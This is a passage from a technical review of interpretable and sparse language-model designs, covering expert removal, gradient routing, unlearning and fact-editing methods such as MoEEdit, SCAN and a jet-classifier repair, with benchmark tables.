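| GPT-2 Small | 124M | 124M | 22.8 | 32.7 | 49.9 | 44.4 |
| GPT-2 Small with SAE | 124M + SAE | 124M + SAE | 31.6 | 38.2 | 55.3 | 49.2 |
| Switch Small | 180M | about 520M | 18.4 | 27.6 | 45.2 | 38.9 |
| MoE-X Small | 180M | about 520M | 19.4 | 28.1 | 43.8 | 42.6 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 354M | 354M | 17.2 | 24.3 | 37.9 | 35.7 |
| Switch Medium | 555M | about 1.8B | 15.4 | 20.8 | 35.4 | 34.7 |
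| MoE-X Medium | 555M | about 1.8B | 14.8 | 21.3 | 35.0 | 35.2 |

The small mixtures that Yang and colleagues describe as 8 × 124M have about 520 million parameters in total, not nearly a billion, because the experts share the attention layers and the vocabulary tables. GPT-2 Small has 124 million parameters, of which about 57 million are MLP weights. Adding seven experts per layer gives the total, and adding one gives the reported 180 million active parameters.

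MoE-X and Switch are the same size, so comparing them shows how much the changes for readability affect performance. MoE-X Small does 2–9% worse than Switch on three of the four collections and about 3% better on the other. At the medium size, each design does better on two. The loss in performance is therefore small and might disappear in larger models, although these results come from single training runs.

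Comparing MoE-X with dense models shows how much memory and compute the experts themselves require. MoE-X Small predicts better than GPT-2 Small but uses 45% more active parameters and about four times the memory for its weights. GPT-2 Medium predicts better than MoE-X Small with fewer total parameters, but it does about twice as much computation per token. Companies that already use mixtures of experts have accepted using more memory to gain speed. If the neurons in their models are also easier to interpret, as Herbst and colleagues argue, these companies get that benefit without additional memory or compute.

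The SAE row shows a different kind of drawback, because users can keep running the original GPT-2 without the SAE's reconstruction. The reconstruction error then makes only the explanation less accurate.

### Bridges to a dense model

Because weight-sparse models need so much compute, Gao and colleagues also tried using a small one to explain an existing dense model. They trained the sparse model together with bridges that translate between the two models' residual streams before every attention and MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder $f_i$, which turns dense activations into sparse ones, and a decoder $g_i$, which turns them back. The encoder is a matrix followed by a step that keeps only the largest activations, and the decoder is just a matrix.

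The sparse model still learns to predict text, but training adds three more terms to its loss. The simplest rewards accurate translation. If $h_i^d$ and $h_i^s$ are the dense and sparse activations at point $i$, it is

$$\sum_i \mathrm{NMSE}\big(f_i(h_i^d),\, h_i^s\big) + \mathrm{NMSE}\big(g_i(h_i^s),\, h_i^d\big)$$

where NMSE is the squared error divided by a measure of the activations' size.

The other two terms test whether each model can continue the other's computation. In one, the dense model runs up to point $i$, the encoder translates its activations, and the sparse model finishes. In the other, the sparse model starts and the dense model finishes. Both terms penalise any difference between the resulting predictions and the dense model's own. A four-layer model has four attention layers and four MLP layers, so there are 256 ways to mix sparse and dense layers, but training covers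 only the mixtures that switch once.

Gao and colleagues tested the bridges by steering a four-layer dense model of Python code. They picked a channel in the sparse model that seemed to represent something useful, calculated how its activation would differ in another situation, and used the bridge to add the corresponding change to the dense model.

- For text with a string in double quotation marks, they changed the channel that tracks the type of mark. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply.
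- For code ending in `return True`, which a new line should follow, they changed a channel that tracks whether the line needs a colon. Moving it towards its value for `while True` made the dense model more likely to write a colon, but the effect was weaker.

These tests show that some of the sparse model's channels correspond to directions that matter in the dense model, but not that the dense model computes those directions in the same way. A bridge could learn to translate "single quotation mark" correctly between two models that detect quotation marks differently. Gao and colleagues also point out that each bridge is effectively an SAE whose features are the sparse model's channels, so it brings back the approximation error that built-in sparsity was meant to avoid.

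Some indirect evidence suggests that sparse and dense models are alike. They mostly predict the same tokens poorly, and the correlation is about as strong as between two dense models with different random initializations. But models can make similar mistakes for different reasons, and some tokens are hard for any model to predict.

### Sparse models for one subject

Bridging a sparse model to a leading model would still take too much compute if the sparse model had to cover everything the leading model can do. Gao and colleagues suggest training a bridged sparse model only on a narrow set of important texts, such as those involving deception or refusals. They haven't tried this yet. It would take less compute, but someone would have to choose the texts, and the sparse model might not cover forms of deception missing from them.

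### Making a trained model sparse

It may take less compute to start with a trained model and remove connections from it. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, did this for attention, which the Sparse Transformer leaves dense. They added a gate to every link between two tokens. Each gate opens with probability $\sigma(q_i \cdot k_j)$, where $q_i$ is one token's query, $k_j$ is the other's key and $\sigma$ here turns any number into a probability. A closed gate blocks the link completely. Training then minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the loss below a target. The algorithm gives sparsity more weight when the loss is under the target and less when it is over.

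| Model | Original loss | Target loss | Links left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124M | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
| OLMo, 7B | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

Both models finished within 0.01 of their targets. In GPT-2, an average attention head used about five of the 2,080 links possible in a 64-token passage. Circuits for the tasks Draye and colleagues studied had up to four times fewer attention heads and up to 100 times fewer connections between components.

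This is a very small penalty for a model of 7 billion parameters, but the method doesn't make neurons more interpretable. It simplifies the connections between tokens, and interpreting the information that passes along them still requires another method, such as the cross-layer transcoders that Draye and colleagues used.

*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies weight sparsity to trained models. It approximates a weight matrix $W$ as a product $AB$ of two sparse matrices. Each column of $A$ and the matching row of $B$ form a new unit that connects a few inputs to a few outputs. Like Mixture of Decoders, this decomposition can permanently replace parts of a trained model.

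Converting all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small to sparse form gave a loss of 3.90. Further training of the non-zero weights lowered it to 3.44, compared with 3.45 for a model trained to be sparse from the start. Both models had about 26.8 million non-zero weights. The conversion used 20.6 million tokens, and the sparse training used 2.9 billion.

This comparison understates how much training the conversion needs, because it leaves out the text that GPT-2 had already learned from. The comparison is fair for someone who already has a trained model, but it doesn't show that sparse training is inefficient. The converted model is also only about 68% sparse, compared with 99.9% for Gao and colleagues' sparsest models. In a larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, Yan and colleagues replaced just one matrix. The method makes connections easier to trace, but they warn against assuming that each unit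 is monosemantic.

### An 8-billion-parameter model with a concept layer

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues at Guide Labs, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a much larger model designed to be interpretable without sparse neurons or weights. The company trained it on about 1.35 trillion tokens. It has a layer of named concepts between an otherwise ordinary transformer and the final step that scores each possible word. An automated system labelled the training text with over 33,000 concepts, and each word's score is an exact sum of contributions from these concepts and an unnamed remainder.

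The concept layer accounts for 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters. Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without the layer, over a 1,000-fold range of computation, and found a small penalty that didn't grow with scale. Steerling-8B's average benchmark score was within about 10% of the scores of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation.

This is good evidence that a large model can have a readable final step without giving up much. But the transformer underneath is still dense, so the layer shows which concepts contributed to a word but not how the model arrived at them. Wong and colleagues' image classifiers had the same limitation, because they also put a sparse last layer on top of dense ones.

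## Changing one behaviour in a model built to be sparse

A sparse model might be worth its drawbacks if it were easier to repair. In the Sparse Transformer, changing an average neuron's value vector would affect the layer's output on only about 1 token in 1,000. If those tokens all involve one concept, the edit should do very little harm elsewhere.

Such an edit can still fail if the neuron has a second purpose, if it shares its concept with other neurons, or if the model has a backup. For example, if two neurons each add 3 to a word's score and the word needs only 2 to be predicted, deleting either neuron alone doesn't change the prediction. The Sparse Transformer's prediction of "mirror" seems to have backups like this. The test on the hunger neuron couldn't detect most of these problems, because it changed the neuron only temporarily and on a single prompt.

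### Removing a subject from Monet

The most extensive removal experiments use Monet, whose layers have 262,144 small experts built from shared parts. Park and colleagues grouped the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, into 14 fields. They assigned an expert to a field if the router was at least twice as likely to choose it in that field as in any other. They then removed all of a field's experts and tested the model on all 14 fields.

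The tested version has 1.4 billion parameters and 24 layers. It reuses each routing decision for four layers, so it has six sets of 262,144 experts, or about 1.57 million in total. History lost the most experts (118,407) and the miscellaneous field "other" the fewest (11,045). On average, a field lost about 2% of all experts.

For comparison, Park and colleagues removed neurons from a dense model of similar size, experts from OLMoE, and SAE features from Gemma 2 2B. The table shows the results in percentage points, averaged over the 14 fields.

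| Model | Parts removed | Change in the target field | Change in the other 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monet | Experts assigned to the field | −2.7 | −0.2 |
| Dense | Neurons assigned to the field | −2.2 | −1.1 |
| OLMoE | Experts most often chosen for the field | −4.9 | −2.2 |
| Gemma 2 with SAEs | Features assigned to the field | −4.2 | −4.0 |

Monet's edits were by far the most selective. Performance fell about 15 times as much in the target field as in the others, compared with about twice as much in the dense model and OLMoE. The selection rules may explain some of this difference. No expert in OLMoE met the twofold rule, so Park and colleagues used a looser one, and they removed about 6% of the dense model's neurons for each field.

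The Gemma row is a poor test of editing with SAE features. Inserting the SAEs' reconstruction lowered the scores by 3.9 points before anyone removed a feature, and removing a field's features then lowered that field's score by only another 0.3 points.

Monet's edits were precise but weak. Before the edits, Monet averaged 35% on MMLU, where guessing gets 25%. After them, it kept on average about three-quarters of its advantage over guessing. Biology fell from 40.5% to 35.8%, while chemistry fell from 29.6% to 24.1%, about the level of guessing. Some of the other results are probably noise. Mathematics started at 25.3%, already about the level of guessing, so its fall to 22.2% can't be lost knowledge. Engineering's fall of 4.1 points amounts to six questions out of 145.

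### Removing a programming language or toxic text

The results for programming languages are much stronger. Park and colleagues applied the same twofold rule to a version of Monet trained on code and measured the share of programming problems it solved in at least one of 100 attempts.

| Language removed | Share of experts removed | Score before | Score after | Average change in five other languages |
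|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 3.6% | 31.6% | 1.1% | −1.1 |
| PHP | 3.4% | 28.2% | 1.6% | −1.1 |
| Lua | 3.1% | 17.0% | 1.2% | −0.6 |
| Java | 5.2% | 28.7% | 8.4% | −1.8 |
| C++ | 4.1% | 27.4% | 12.2% | −1.8 |
| JavaScript | 11.1% | 30.4% | 21.3% | −1.4 |

Removing the experts for Python, PHP or Lua almost eliminated the model's ability to write that language. When Park and colleagues asked the edited model to complete a Python function, it wrote a shell script in one case and something like C in another. The model retained the most ability in JavaScript, even though JavaScript had the most experts removed, so other experts must also support it. Some side effects on other languages were larger than average. Removing the Java experts, for example, lowered the Python score by 5.3 points.

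Programming languages may be easier to remove than school subjects because their symbols and keywords are distinctive. A router can distinguish Python from PHP using a few tokens, but biology and health share much of their vocabulary.

To reduce toxic text, Park and colleagues calculated the correlation between each expert's routing score and the toxicity of the text, then removed every expert whose correlation was above a threshold. They gave the model prompts that tend to produce toxic replies and sampled 25 continuations of each.

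| Correlation threshold | Experts removed | Prompts with at least one toxic continuation | Average on eight general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 92.6% | 47.8% |
| 0.2 | 1.0% | 90.9% | 47.9% |
| 0.1 | 4.1% | 76.8% | 47.8% |
| 0.05 | 14.4% | 56.4% | 46.7% |

The third row shows a modest improvement with no measurable loss in general performance. But an expert's correlation with toxicity doesn't mean that it produces toxic text. One expert with a correlation of 0.34, high enough for removal at every threshold, responds to words for diseases. Another responds to "damn", including in "so damn good". Eight general benchmarks might not show that a model has become worse at discussing illness.

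Of the four tests of an edit, Monet does best on sparing related cases. The edits worked well for some languages but only partly for subjects and toxicity. General ability held up on the benchmarks used with the toxicity edits. For the subject edits, scores in the other 13 fields are a rough substitute for a test of general ability. Park and colleagues didn't test whether the removals hold under rewording, such as when someone asks a biology question in conversation. They also only removed abilities, which is easier than replacing one answer with another.

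Removing an expert also leaves its weights in the model, because each of its halves belongs to 511 other experts. Removal only stops the model from using those two halves together, and someone with access to the model could allow the pair again.

Having many small experts probably makes it easier to change one behaviour without affecting others. *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (2024) tested this in image classifiers by removing one expert at a time and comparing the damage with an ideal case where only one class of image loses accuracy. The results came steadily closer to the ideal as the number of experts rose from 32 to 1,024. In the model with 32 experts, a single expert handled images of alligators, limousines and a quilt.

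### Codes that are either on or off

An earlier design made hidden states easier to change by building them from a fixed list of vectors, called codes. Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, took trained transformers and replaced the output $h$ of chosen layers or attention heads with

$$\sum_{i \in S} c_i$$

where $S$ contains the $k$ codes most similar in direction to $h$. They then trained the whole model further so that it could work with the codes. Every code is either fully on or off, so there are no weak activations with a different meaning. An editor can switch on the codes for a topic such as dragons, and the model writes about dragons.

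The clearest test used number sequences from an invented machine with 100 states, each of which could lead to ten others. With $k = 1$, individual codes identified the machine's states with 97% precision, compared with 71% for the best neurons. When Tamkin and colleagues replaced the codes for one state with those for another in every MLP layer, the model predicted numbers that would follow the new state. Changing only one layer had a much smaller effect, because several layers carried the same information.

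Such a tight limit also damaged the model. Only 64% of its transitions between states were valid, compared with 97% for the original. Allowing 128 codes at a time raised this to 96%, but anyone editing the model would then have far more codes to consider. In a language model with 410 million parameters, limiting each attention head to eight codes raised the loss from 2.41 to 2.74, about the same as that of an ordinary model with 160 million parameters.

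SAEs soon became more popular for this kind of work. They let a feature's strength vary and don't require retraining the model.

### Editing a sparse last layer

The image and text classifiers of Wong and colleagues allow an even simpler edit, because deleting one weight in the last layer changes only one class's score. The same is true of a dense last layer, but there the deletion often has little effect because thousands of other features support the same class. Removing every class's ten strongest features therefore reduced accuracy far more with the sparse layer than with the dense one.

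That experiment shows that edits to a short list have a large effect. It doesn't show that an edit to one class leaves the others unchanged, because it changed every class at once. Editing the last layer also can't change the features themselves. If the dense layers below produce a feature that mixes snow with huskies, an edit can make the model ignore that feature but can't separate the two.

Steerling-8B later used a similar last step in a large language model. Users can subtract a named concept's exact contribution to a word's score, but the unnamed remainder could still carry the same information and would then compensate for the removal.

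### Circuits that nobody has rewritten

There seems to be no published experiment in which someone deleted or rewrote a whole circuit in a weight-sparse model and then measured the model's loss on everything else, although these models seem ideal for precise edits because some of their circuits are small enough to change by hand. Gao and colleagues switched off the nodes in their circuits and found that performance on the task collapsed, but this covers only the first of the four tests. When they measured loss on code in general, they had changed only part of a circuit. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim measured the effect of deleting single weights, and the steering through bridges changed a dense model's activations only temporarily.

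The circuit for closing strings would be a good place to start. Its neurons and attention channels have 41 connections, and the circuit uses nine of them. A researcher could delete either the neurons and channels, which would cut all 41 connections, or only the nine, and compare how much each deletion raises the loss on code without strings.

Changing a single weight could be enough to rewrite the circuit. This weight carries the attention head's output to channel 83, whose sign determines which quotation mark the model predicts. If this description is right, flipping the weight's sign should make the model close most strings with the wrong mark. The edit might also affect the text inside strings, because other parts of the model may use channel 83.

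### How an edit reroutes later tokens

Researchers have tested editing more thoroughly in large mixtures of experts, but sparsity is mostly an obstacle there. The usual way to change a fact in a dense model is to find a small change to $V_{out}$ that produces the new answer on the chosen prompts and barely changes the layer's output on other text. In a mixture of experts, several experts contribute to each output, so the editor has to divide the change among them. Solving for all the experts together is also very slow, because a layer may have 128 of them.

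Gu, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *MoEEdit* that an edit in one layer changes the vectors that later routers receive, so those routers may select different experts. For example, suppose a router sends a token to expert A if the first entry of its vector is larger, and to expert B if the second is larger. A token with the vector (1.0, 0.9) goes to A. If an edit in an earlier layer adds (−0.1, 0.1), the vector becomes (0.9, 1.0) and the token goes to B, which may have learned something quite different. A small edit can therefore have a large effect on text unrelated to the edited fact.

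Gu and colleagues measured how similar the selected experts were before and after editing by dividing the number selected both times by the number selected at least once. They made 1,000 edits to Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 8 of 128 experts per layer. After ordinary fine-tuning of one layer, the similarity on unedited facts was 25–31% in later layers, so only three or four of the eight experts stayed the same.

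MoEEdit restricts each expert's update to activation patterns that ordinary text rarely produces. Suppose an expert has two neurons, and its activations on ordinary text always look like (3, 0) or (1, 0). On the prompt about the fact to be changed, they are (1, 0.5). The method discards the first entry and edits only the second neuron's value vector. If the edit adds $\delta$ to that vector, the expert's output changes by $0.5\,\delta$ on the prompt and not at all on ordinary text, so later routers receive the same vectors as before on ordinary text. Real experts rarely leave a whole neuron unused, so MoEEdit uses 100,000 text samples to look for unused combinations of neurons. It then updates the experts one at a time, in several passes, instead of solving for all of them together.

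With this method, the similarity was 87–90%, so between seven and eight of the eight experts stayed the same. Without the restriction, the similarity was about 73%. The next table gives scores on CounterFact, where a typical edit changes the model's answer for who owns Bing Videos to Google.

| Model | Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | No edit | 13.3 | 15.1 | 84.5 |
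| | Fine-tuning | 80.7 | 64.0 | 41.4 |
| | MoEEdit | 99.3 | 94.1 | 81.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | No edit | 11.8 | 14.7 | 84.5 |
| | Fine-tuning | 83.4 | 58.4 | 55.7 |
| | MoEEdit | 95.9 | 44.1 | 81.1 |

Efficacy is the share of edited prompts on which the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. Generalisation is the same share for reworded prompts, and specificity is the share of prompts about similar subjects on which the true answer is still more probable. MoEEdit does very well on Qwen, but on GPT-OSS the old answer is still more probable for more than half of the rewordings. The efficacy test is fairly lenient, because the new answer doesn't have to be the model's most probable output. On a second dataset, zsRE, it does have to be, and efficacy on Qwen was 84.5 and generalisation 78.0.

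*Scalable Knowledge Editing for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs via Tensor-Structured Updates* (Maksimov, Aletov and colleagues, 2026) presents a later method whose main advantage is speed. The method treats a layer's experts as a stack of similar matrices and limits the edit to the main patterns by which those matrices vary. It solves for the edit only once, at the last layer to be edited, and applies smaller versions of it to earlier layers. Once the target outputs were ready, making 1,000 edits to Qwen3-30B-A3B took 77 seconds instead of 477.

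In their tests on that model, the faster method scored 82.6 on generalisation and 79.6 on specificity, while MoEEdit scored 86.5 and 83.5. The generalisation gap was wider on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model whose neurons Tigges and colleagues found mostly readable, where the faster method scored 68.4 and MoEEdit scored 78.6. Neither group reports benchmarks of general ability, which is the fourth test.

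Both methods calculate a change for all the experts that handle a prompt, usually across several layers. Neither depends on knowing what any expert or neuron means, so these results don't support the idea that readable parts make editing easier.

Routing causes a different problem when the aim is to erase knowledge. According to *GRIP* (2026), standard unlearning methods can train the router to avoid the experts that hold the knowledge, while leaving those experts' weights intact. Someone who controls the model can then force it to use those experts and recover much of the seemingly erased knowledge. *SEUF* (2024) found that concentrating the changes on the most relevant expert worked better than changing several. Changing experts that process every token did more damage to the rest of the model.

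### Choosing in advance where a capability goes

Researchers can decide during training where in a model a capability will go, instead of searching for it in the finished model. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) does this by controlling which weights each piece of text can change. Training normally adjusts every weight using its gradient, which estimates how a small change in that weight would affect the loss. Gradient routing sets some of these gradients to zero so that, for example, text about viruses trains only a reserved group of neurons. Deleting those neurons afterwards should remove what the model learned from that text.

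The method can also create an interpretable unit. Cloud and colleagues trained a 303-million-parameter model so that learning to predict the word "California" changed only the weights that write to one entry of the residual stream in the middle layers. That entry also came to represent Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, although the researchers had applied this restriction only to "California". Adding a number to the entry made the model write about California.

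The gradient routing paper calls this spread to related concepts absorption, which is unrelated to the SAE problem of the same name. It matters because some relevant text usually goes unlabelled. Once the reserved neurons can predict text about viruses, they also help predict similar unlabelled text, so the rest of the network is less likely to learn the same thing. In a small model trained on children's stories, gradient routing removed knowledge of forests and trees better than leaving the labelled stories out of training when some relevant stories had no label. When all the relevant stories were labelled, leaving them out removed the knowledge more robustly.

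Gradient routing made the model worse at other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text routed. The damage was even clearer in a larger test, where Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words about viruses and biology to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers of a 0.7-billion-parameter model. Deleting the neurons was not selective by itself, since it raised the loss by 1.69 on text about dangerous biology and by 1.94 on ordinary educational text. They then trained the model briefly on ordinary text, and afterwards on two documents about dangerous biology to see whether the knowledge came back. The final result was selective, with the loss still up by 0.18 on dangerous biology but only 0.03 on ordinary text.

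Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reduced this problem by preparing the model for the deletion. Text with the unwanted label trains only the reserved neurons and attention heads. These are switched off during training on some of the other text, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. Unlabelled text trains the whole model.

They used this method to remove knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. At the same loss on other subjects, the model was worse at biology than models trained without the biology articles. The method needed about 6% more computation to reach a given level of general knowledge. The removal was also hard to reverse. Bringing the model's loss back to normal required training on 92 million tokens of biology, the same number as for a model never trained on biology or related subjects. After a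 standard unlearning method, it took 13 million.

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) extends the idea to existing mixtures of experts. It adds new experts to a trained model, moves hazardous knowledge into them, and deletes them from the public version. General ability stays almost the same, and authorised users can keep the full version. But the deletion needed a light round of ordinary unlearning to match the best existing methods, so some of the knowledge must have remained elsewhere in the model.

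All of these methods require someone to know what to remove before the relevant training ends. An engineer who finds an unexpected fault in a finished model has no part set aside to delete. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) partly addresses this by using a detector to flag bad behaviour while the model learns from rewards. Each flagged example trains only a removable add-on, at double strength to make up for the blocked updates. Examples of bad behaviour that the detector misses train the rest of the model as usual, unless the add-on has already learned to produce that behaviour.

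## Changing one behaviour in an ordinary dense model

Most engineers who need to change a behaviour have an ordinary dense model, with no small experts to delete and no neurons reserved for the purpose. Edits to a sparse model would have to work better than the methods these engineers already have, such as fine-tuning, editing through learned features and editing the model's own neurons.

### Finding a fact and changing it

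In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found that locating a fact in a model with causal tracing gave almost no indication of which layer's weights were best to edit to change that fact. Causal tracing adds noise to the subject of a prompt so that the model loses the answer, then restores the normal activations in one layer at a time. If restoring a layer brings the answer back, that layer seems to be where the model recalls the fact. But when the researchers edited facts in different layers, some layers were easier to edit than others, whatever the tracing showed.

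Tracing finds a place the information passes through, but edits in many other places may also change the answer. Suppose layer 5 retrieves the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and later layers pass "Paris" along. Tracing might identify layer 5, but an edit in layer 12 could replace "Paris" with "Rome" just as well, and an edit in layer 3 could change what layer 5 receives.

The result is about whole layers, so finer localisation could still help. But Shone and Dunlap found that facts are usually spread over many neurons, so even an engineer with an exact list of the neurons behind a fact may have to edit many of them.

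### Switching off an unwanted cue

Learned features have been more useful for removing a cue that a model shouldn't use. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on a small language model's activations to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier learned to rely on gender. The researchers found the SAE features that most affected its answers, inspected them, and switched off the ones about gender. The classifier then did much better on biographies where gender and profession were unrelated, although it had never trained on any. The edit only had to work for this one classifier, so the experiment barely tests for side effects on the language model's other abilities.

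Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, made permanent edits to image classifiers. The method trains an SAE on the activations just before a classifier's last layer and picks a feature that is strong for one class, such as churches. It then scales the last layer's weights:

$$w'_{ij} = w_{ij} \cdot \max(0,\; 1 - \alpha |c_j|)$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the weight from activation $j$ to class $i$, $c_j$ is entry $j$ of the feature's output vector, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. With $\alpha = 2$, the edit reduces $w_{ij}$ to a fifth of its original value when $c_j = 0.4$ and leaves it unchanged when $c_j = 0$.

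On a dataset with ten classes, suppressing the church feature cut accuracy on churches to nearly zero with little effect on the other nine classes. SAEs trained from ten different random starts gave similar results, though their features could vary. The edit was less selective on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and more features shared between them.

Suppressing a feature that several classes share can have unexpected effects. One feature responded to towers, including the column shape of some old petrol pumps. Suppressing it lowered accuracy on petrol pumps, slightly raised accuracy on chain saws, and hardly affected churches, which the model can also recognise by other features, such as steeples and stained glass. Given the label "tower", most people would have expected accuracy to fall on churches and not on petrol pumps, and probably nobody would have predicted the change for chain saws.

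Flovik also tried ROME, which computes a small weight change from a single example without using SAE features. ROME removed the church class about as well, as did temporary steering with the same SAE feature. The features therefore didn't make this edit more precise, but they let the researcher see what it changed and adjust its strength.

### Replacing facts through transcoder features

Replacing a fact is harder than suppressing a class, because the model has to give a particular new answer. SCAN, the method of Liu and colleagues, does this through the features of a transcoder:

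1. It runs a prompt that produces the old answer and records which features fire.
2. It estimates how much each feature affects the later ones and the answer, including indirect effects. If feature A's effect on B is 0.5 and B's effect on the answer is 0.4, the route through B contributes 0.2.
3. It keeps the influential features that fire on the last token of the subject's name.
4. It trains new output vectors for those features until the model gives the new answer.
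5. On later prompts, it compares the active features with the saved ones. If they overlap enough, it adds the difference between the new and old output vectors to the residual stream.

The third step matters because many influential features are too general. For a prompt about the mother tongue of the mathematician Thomas Joannes Stieltjes, two of the influential features were for languages in general. Both also fired on a prompt about Arend Lijphart's native language, so editing them could have changed both answers.

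To measure this problem, Liu and colleagues divided the number of features that two prompts share by the number that appear in either. These are the averages for Qwen3-8B:

| Features compared | Overlap with a rewording of the edited fact | Overlap with a prompt about another subject |
|---|---|---|
| All influential features | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Only those on the subject's last token | 0.59 | 0.16 |

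Without the restriction, the edited prompt had slightly more in common with a prompt about somebody else than with a rewording of itself.

The next table gives scores after 1,000 successive edits to the same model, using facts from CounterFact.

| Method | Reliability | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 6.2 | 3.1 | 5.1 |
| AlphaEdit, which changes weights | 91.9 | 25.9 | 74.5 |
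| GRACE, which stores edits outside the weights | 100 | 0.7 | 100 |
| SCAN | 100 | 98.3 | 93.0 |

SCAN's reliability stayed at 100 across all three models and datasets, and its locality ranged from 89 to 100. Models edited with SCAN also kept their scores on six general benchmarks after 3,000 edits, while two methods that change weights reduced accuracy to almost zero after 2,000.

These are very good results, but they depend heavily on the trigger in the fifth step. With an overlap threshold of 0.25, the trigger accepted 99% of rewordings and rejected 93% of prompts about other subjects. These figures are close to SCAN's generalization and locality scores, which suggests that most of SCAN's mistakes come from the trigger. When the trigger stays off, the model runs exactly as before, which helps explain why its general ability survives. GRACE works in a similar way but compares hidden states,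 and it almost never recognises a rewording.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that transcoder features can detect a subject. It is weaker evidence that one can rewrite a fact inside a model without harming neighbouring facts, because SCAN leaves the model's weights unchanged and the old fact in place. Users also have to keep running the transcoder and storing the edits.

### A flaw in a particle-physics model

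*Weight-space programming and mechanistic interpretability for model editing in particle physics* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and Petersen, November 2026) compares a permanent edit through SAE features with two other repairs of the same flaw in OmniLearned, a transformer that classifies jets, which are sprays of particles from collisions. Physicists can set its smallest version to select 80% of the jets that come from W bosons. Adding one photon with 0.1% of a jet's momentum should change almost nothing, but it cut this share to 54%.

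The flaw came from the training data. Two of the model's seven datasets had different minimum particle energies, so a very low-energy neutral particle was a sign that a jet came from the dataset with the lower minimum. When the researchers added a photon with such low energy to a jet from the other dataset, the model assigned a 98.5% probability to the wrong dataset. This flaw made the model's other answers unreliable.

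They then traced most of the change in the model's score to three attention heads. The main head gave the added photon 57% of its attention, and restoring that head's normal output removed 58% of the change. The other two heads accounted for most of the rest. The researchers trained an SAE with 4,096 features on the input to each head. At the main head, one feature fired on every weak neutral particle they added but on only 0.8% of the real neutral particles in the first dataset.

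They also tested Cammarata's view that ordinary neurons are clean enough to use directly, counting entries in a particle's running vector as neurons too. Some neurons separated the weak particles from real ones well on average, but none did so as cleanly as the SAE features. With thresholds strict enough to reject every real particle in the first dataset, the SAE features detected 73–89% of the weak ones, while the best single neuron detected 62%. The features were moderately better detectors, but the test didn't cover small groups of neurons.

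To make the repair permanent, Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues removed the feature's direction from the weights that each head uses to compute its keys, which determine how much attention a particle gets. If $u$ is the feature's output vector, scaled to length 1, and $W_K$ is the key matrix, the edit is

$$W_K \rightarrow W_K (I - u u^\top)$$

Take one row of the matrix, (1, 2), and let $u$ be (0.6, 0.8). The edit turns the row into (−0.32, 0.24).

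| Input | Product with the row before | Product after |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4), which points along $u$ | 11 | 0 |
| (4, −3), at right angles to $u$ | −2 | −2 |
| (2, 0), partly along $u$ | 2 | −0.64 |

The head can no longer detect anything along $u$, and inputs at right angles to $u$ are unaffected. But the edit also changes the third input, which might represent something the model needs.

The researchers' main test of the repair was to add a weak photon or another weak neutral particle and measure how much the model's scores still changed, as a fraction of the change before the repair. Editing one head left 0.53 of the original change, editing two left 0.37, and editing three left 0.11. Accuracy on normal jets fell by only 0.06 percentage points. The edit has 1,533 free parameters but alters more weights than that, because it changes many of them together.

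The researchers found the main side effect by making three realistic changes to the jets, such as spreading the particles more widely, and comparing the model's reactions before and after the edit. Accuracy on normal jets didn't reveal it. The reaction that changed most fell to 0.78 of its original size. Removing only half of the direction raised this to 0.87 but left 0.30 of the flaw.

The comparison methods were fine-tuning with a loss designed for this flaw, and edits written by AI agents. The agents used Claude Opus 5.5. They could do calculations on the weights and query an evaluation tool about the model's behaviour up to 50 times, but they couldn't train the model.

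| Method | Free parameters, small model | Reaction to realistic changes, small model | Flaw left, small model | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE edit | 1,533 | 0.78 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| Fine-tuning | 63,240 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| AI agents | 10,122 | 1.01 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

The SAE edit was the smallest but least effective, and it became much less effective in larger models. In the large model, no single head accounted for more than 25% of the flaw, and the edit covered only four heads. Facts spread over many neurons pose the same difficulty. Even when a feature is perfectly readable, the model may use the information in too many places for a small edit to reach.

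The SAE edit had one clear advantage over fine-tuning in the small model. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues trained a new output layer to estimate a jet's mass from each repaired model's internal vectors. A weak photon changed the estimate by 10.6 GeV (a unit of mass and energy) in the original model, 5.0 GeV after fine-tuning, and 1.1 GeV after either the SAE edit or the agents' edit. Fine-tuning had evidently left some of the flaw in those vectors. In the large model, however, the photon changed the estimate less after fine-tuning (1.8 GeV) than after the SAE edit (6.5 GeV).

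The agents' repairs also bear on whether localisation helps editing. Most of the agents built a small detector for weak neutral particles in an early layer and then hid those particles from the rest of the network. None of the edits acted mainly on the attention head that the researchers had identified as the main cause. Agents that knew about the energy limits, which explain why the flaw existed, reached a good repair after fewer queries. Even with the same instructions, the agents' edits ranged from 142 to about 10,000 free parameters.

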